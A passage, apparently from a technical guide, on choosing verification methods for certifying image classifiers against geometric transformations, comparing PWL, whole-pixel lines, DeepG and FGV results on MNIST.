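| Camera motion over a flat surface | 1 | Small | Whole-pixel lines for homographies | Start below 1° |

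PWL is worth trying on a small network when whole-pixel lines narrowly fail and further splitting is impractical. It needs a verifier that accepts several lines per pixel, and a run can take many minutes.

The advice for three or more parameters has the least support. For MNIST images with scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changing together, DeepG certified 34% of images on a network trained against pixel noise, and FGV certified 92.6% on one trained with CGT. The difference again reflects both training and verification, but it is large enough to make retraining worth considering before using more computation on proofs.
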